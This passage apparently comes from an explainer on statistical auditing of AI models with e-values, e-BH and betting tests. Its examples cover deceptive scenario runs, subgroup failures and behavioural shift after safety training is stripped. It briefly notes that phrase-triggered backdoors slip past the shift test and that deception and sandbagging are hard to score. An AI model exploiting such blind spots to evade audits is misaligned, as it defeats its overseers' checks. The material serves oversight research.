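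In the example, about 460 scenarios had five or more deceptions in their first 20 runs, and 305 of those are real. Suppose the auditors run these 460 another 20 times and continue the three-to-one bets. A scenario with 12 deceptions in 40 runs has an e-value of 467. About 209 scenarios have e-values at least that high, and a list of that length requires each e-value to be at least 191. The shortlist therefore grows from 45 flags to about 209, of which about one is false. This takes 9,200 new runs on top of the original 80,000.

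Each new bet has to be fair given everything the auditors have already seen, including the results for other flags. After reading a transcript to judge deception, they can't bet on whether the same transcript shows sycophancy.

More data can also weaken a flag. Two runs without a deception reduce an e-value of 150 to 91, which is too low for a list of 300. Auditors testing a single flag can avoid this problem by using the highest total the bet ever reached. Ville's inequality guarantees that a bet on a null flag has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

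Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, show that this doesn't extend to lists. If auditors apply e-BH to the highest total for each flag, the false discovery rate can exceed the target. Their counterexample has two null flags whose totals usually start at zero but occasionally both start high. At each later step, either both totals halve or one doubles while the other halves. Each bet is fair, but the two totals often peak at different times, so using both peaks can combine high values that never occurred together. In a million simulations, the false discovery rate was about 1.08 times the target. Closed e-BH also fails in this example.

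That excess is small, and using the highest totals is safe if the flags are independent. In a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, the false discovery rate still stayed below the target because e-BH is very conservative. Auditors who want a guarantee can shrink each highest total with a formula called an adjuster. One adjuster takes the square root and subtracts 1, so a flag needs a highest total of about 18,000 to reach 133. Tavyrikov and colleagues found that adjusters appreciably reduce power. Auditors usually do better to use the current totals and stop running a scenario once its e-value is high enough.

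### Testing whether any failure exists

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues apply e-processes to AI audits in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. An auditor, which may be a person or a program, chooses what to test next in light of earlier results and can stop at any time. The method tests two opposed null hypotheses:

- **The model's null** is that the system performs at or above a chosen level on every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of inputs, such as 5%. Rejecting it means that the auditor has shown that a failure exists.
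- **The auditor's null** is that, within a budget of m observations, the auditor's strategy will settle on subgroups where performance really is below that level. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

To test the null hypothesis that a system meets its required accuracy, the auditor bets that it will get the next case wrong. Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40 / 0.15, or 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60 / 0.85, or 0.71. If the auditor starts with $1 and the system gets five of ten cases wrong, the total reaches about $24. This is above the $20 threshold (1 / 0.05), so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

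An auditor who is still exploring will lose many early bets. The researchers therefore tried versions that estimate the failure rate as they go, and others that divide the initial stake among many possible starting times, so that early losses use up only part of it. The version that combined both methods performed best.

The test of the auditor's null uses the opposite bet, that answers will be right more often than required. It can't usefully begin before observation m. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure may see the same results as one who never will, and the researchers prove that no valid test can tell them apart. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so running the two tests together needs no correction.

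Passing an audit shows little if the auditor is weak. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find any failure that exists.

The main experiment used 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA dataset. The researchers simulated which answers were right so they could plant a weakness in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%, but accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the most severe version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. Each audit could use up to 250 observations, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

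The adaptive auditor, a set of small neural networks that predicted where the system would fail, found a planted weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which often passed the flawed system. When there was no weakness, no method reported one, but the auditors that were better at finding weaknesses needed more observations before they could pass the system.

The paper's claim that an audit can reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations applies to favourable cases. An auditor needed about 15 to 25 observations when it knew where the weakness was, and will usually need more if it has to search for it.

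In the second experiment, the system had to extract 28 categories of information from the clinical notes described earlier. The auditor tended to sample a category more often when the system was less accurate on it (correlation −0.84). The best betting method again needed fewer observations than every alternative except an auditor told in advance which categories were weak.

The test establishes only that some failure exists. The auditor's money can grow through bets on several subgroups, so the total doesn't show which of them are truly below the required level. If auditors reported the ten categories that the program had sampled most, nothing would limit the share of false alarms among them. To report a list, they could keep a separate bet for each of the 28 categories and apply e-BH. With a 10% target, each category on a list of four would need an e-value of at least 70.

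### Detecting a change between model versions

Betting can also show whether an update has changed a model's behaviour. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to the old and new versions and score each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches which scores are typical of the old version. Each new pair of responses then multiplies the money by

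(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

If the two versions behave alike, the difference between the φ terms averages zero. The tolerance ε allows for small changes the auditors don't mind. If ε is zero, any change counts. Setting it to 0.0038 divides the money by about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so a slight difference won't be enough to win. The test reports a change when the total reaches 20.

The researchers removed the safety training from three older models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, saving ten altered versions of each. For Llama, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it detected larger changes sooner. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the test reported a change less than 5% of the time.

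They also trained Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, and each set made it more toxic. With a tolerance equal to the effect of changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

For translation, the researchers compared Llama with Aya 23 8B, a stronger multilingual model. They set the tolerance to the change caused by adding examples to Llama's prompt. The test detected the difference between the models in nearly all of 32 trials after 100 samples.

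The method can miss rare changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers, because ordinary prompts won't reveal them. It also needs a reliable score, and the researchers say that scoring behaviours such as deception and sandbagging reliably is still an open problem.

Each test gives one e-value for one behaviour. An audit of 20 behaviours could apply e-BH to the results, even if all 20 scores come from the same responses. With a 10% target, auditors could report five changed behaviours if each had an e-value of at least 40, twice what a single test requires.
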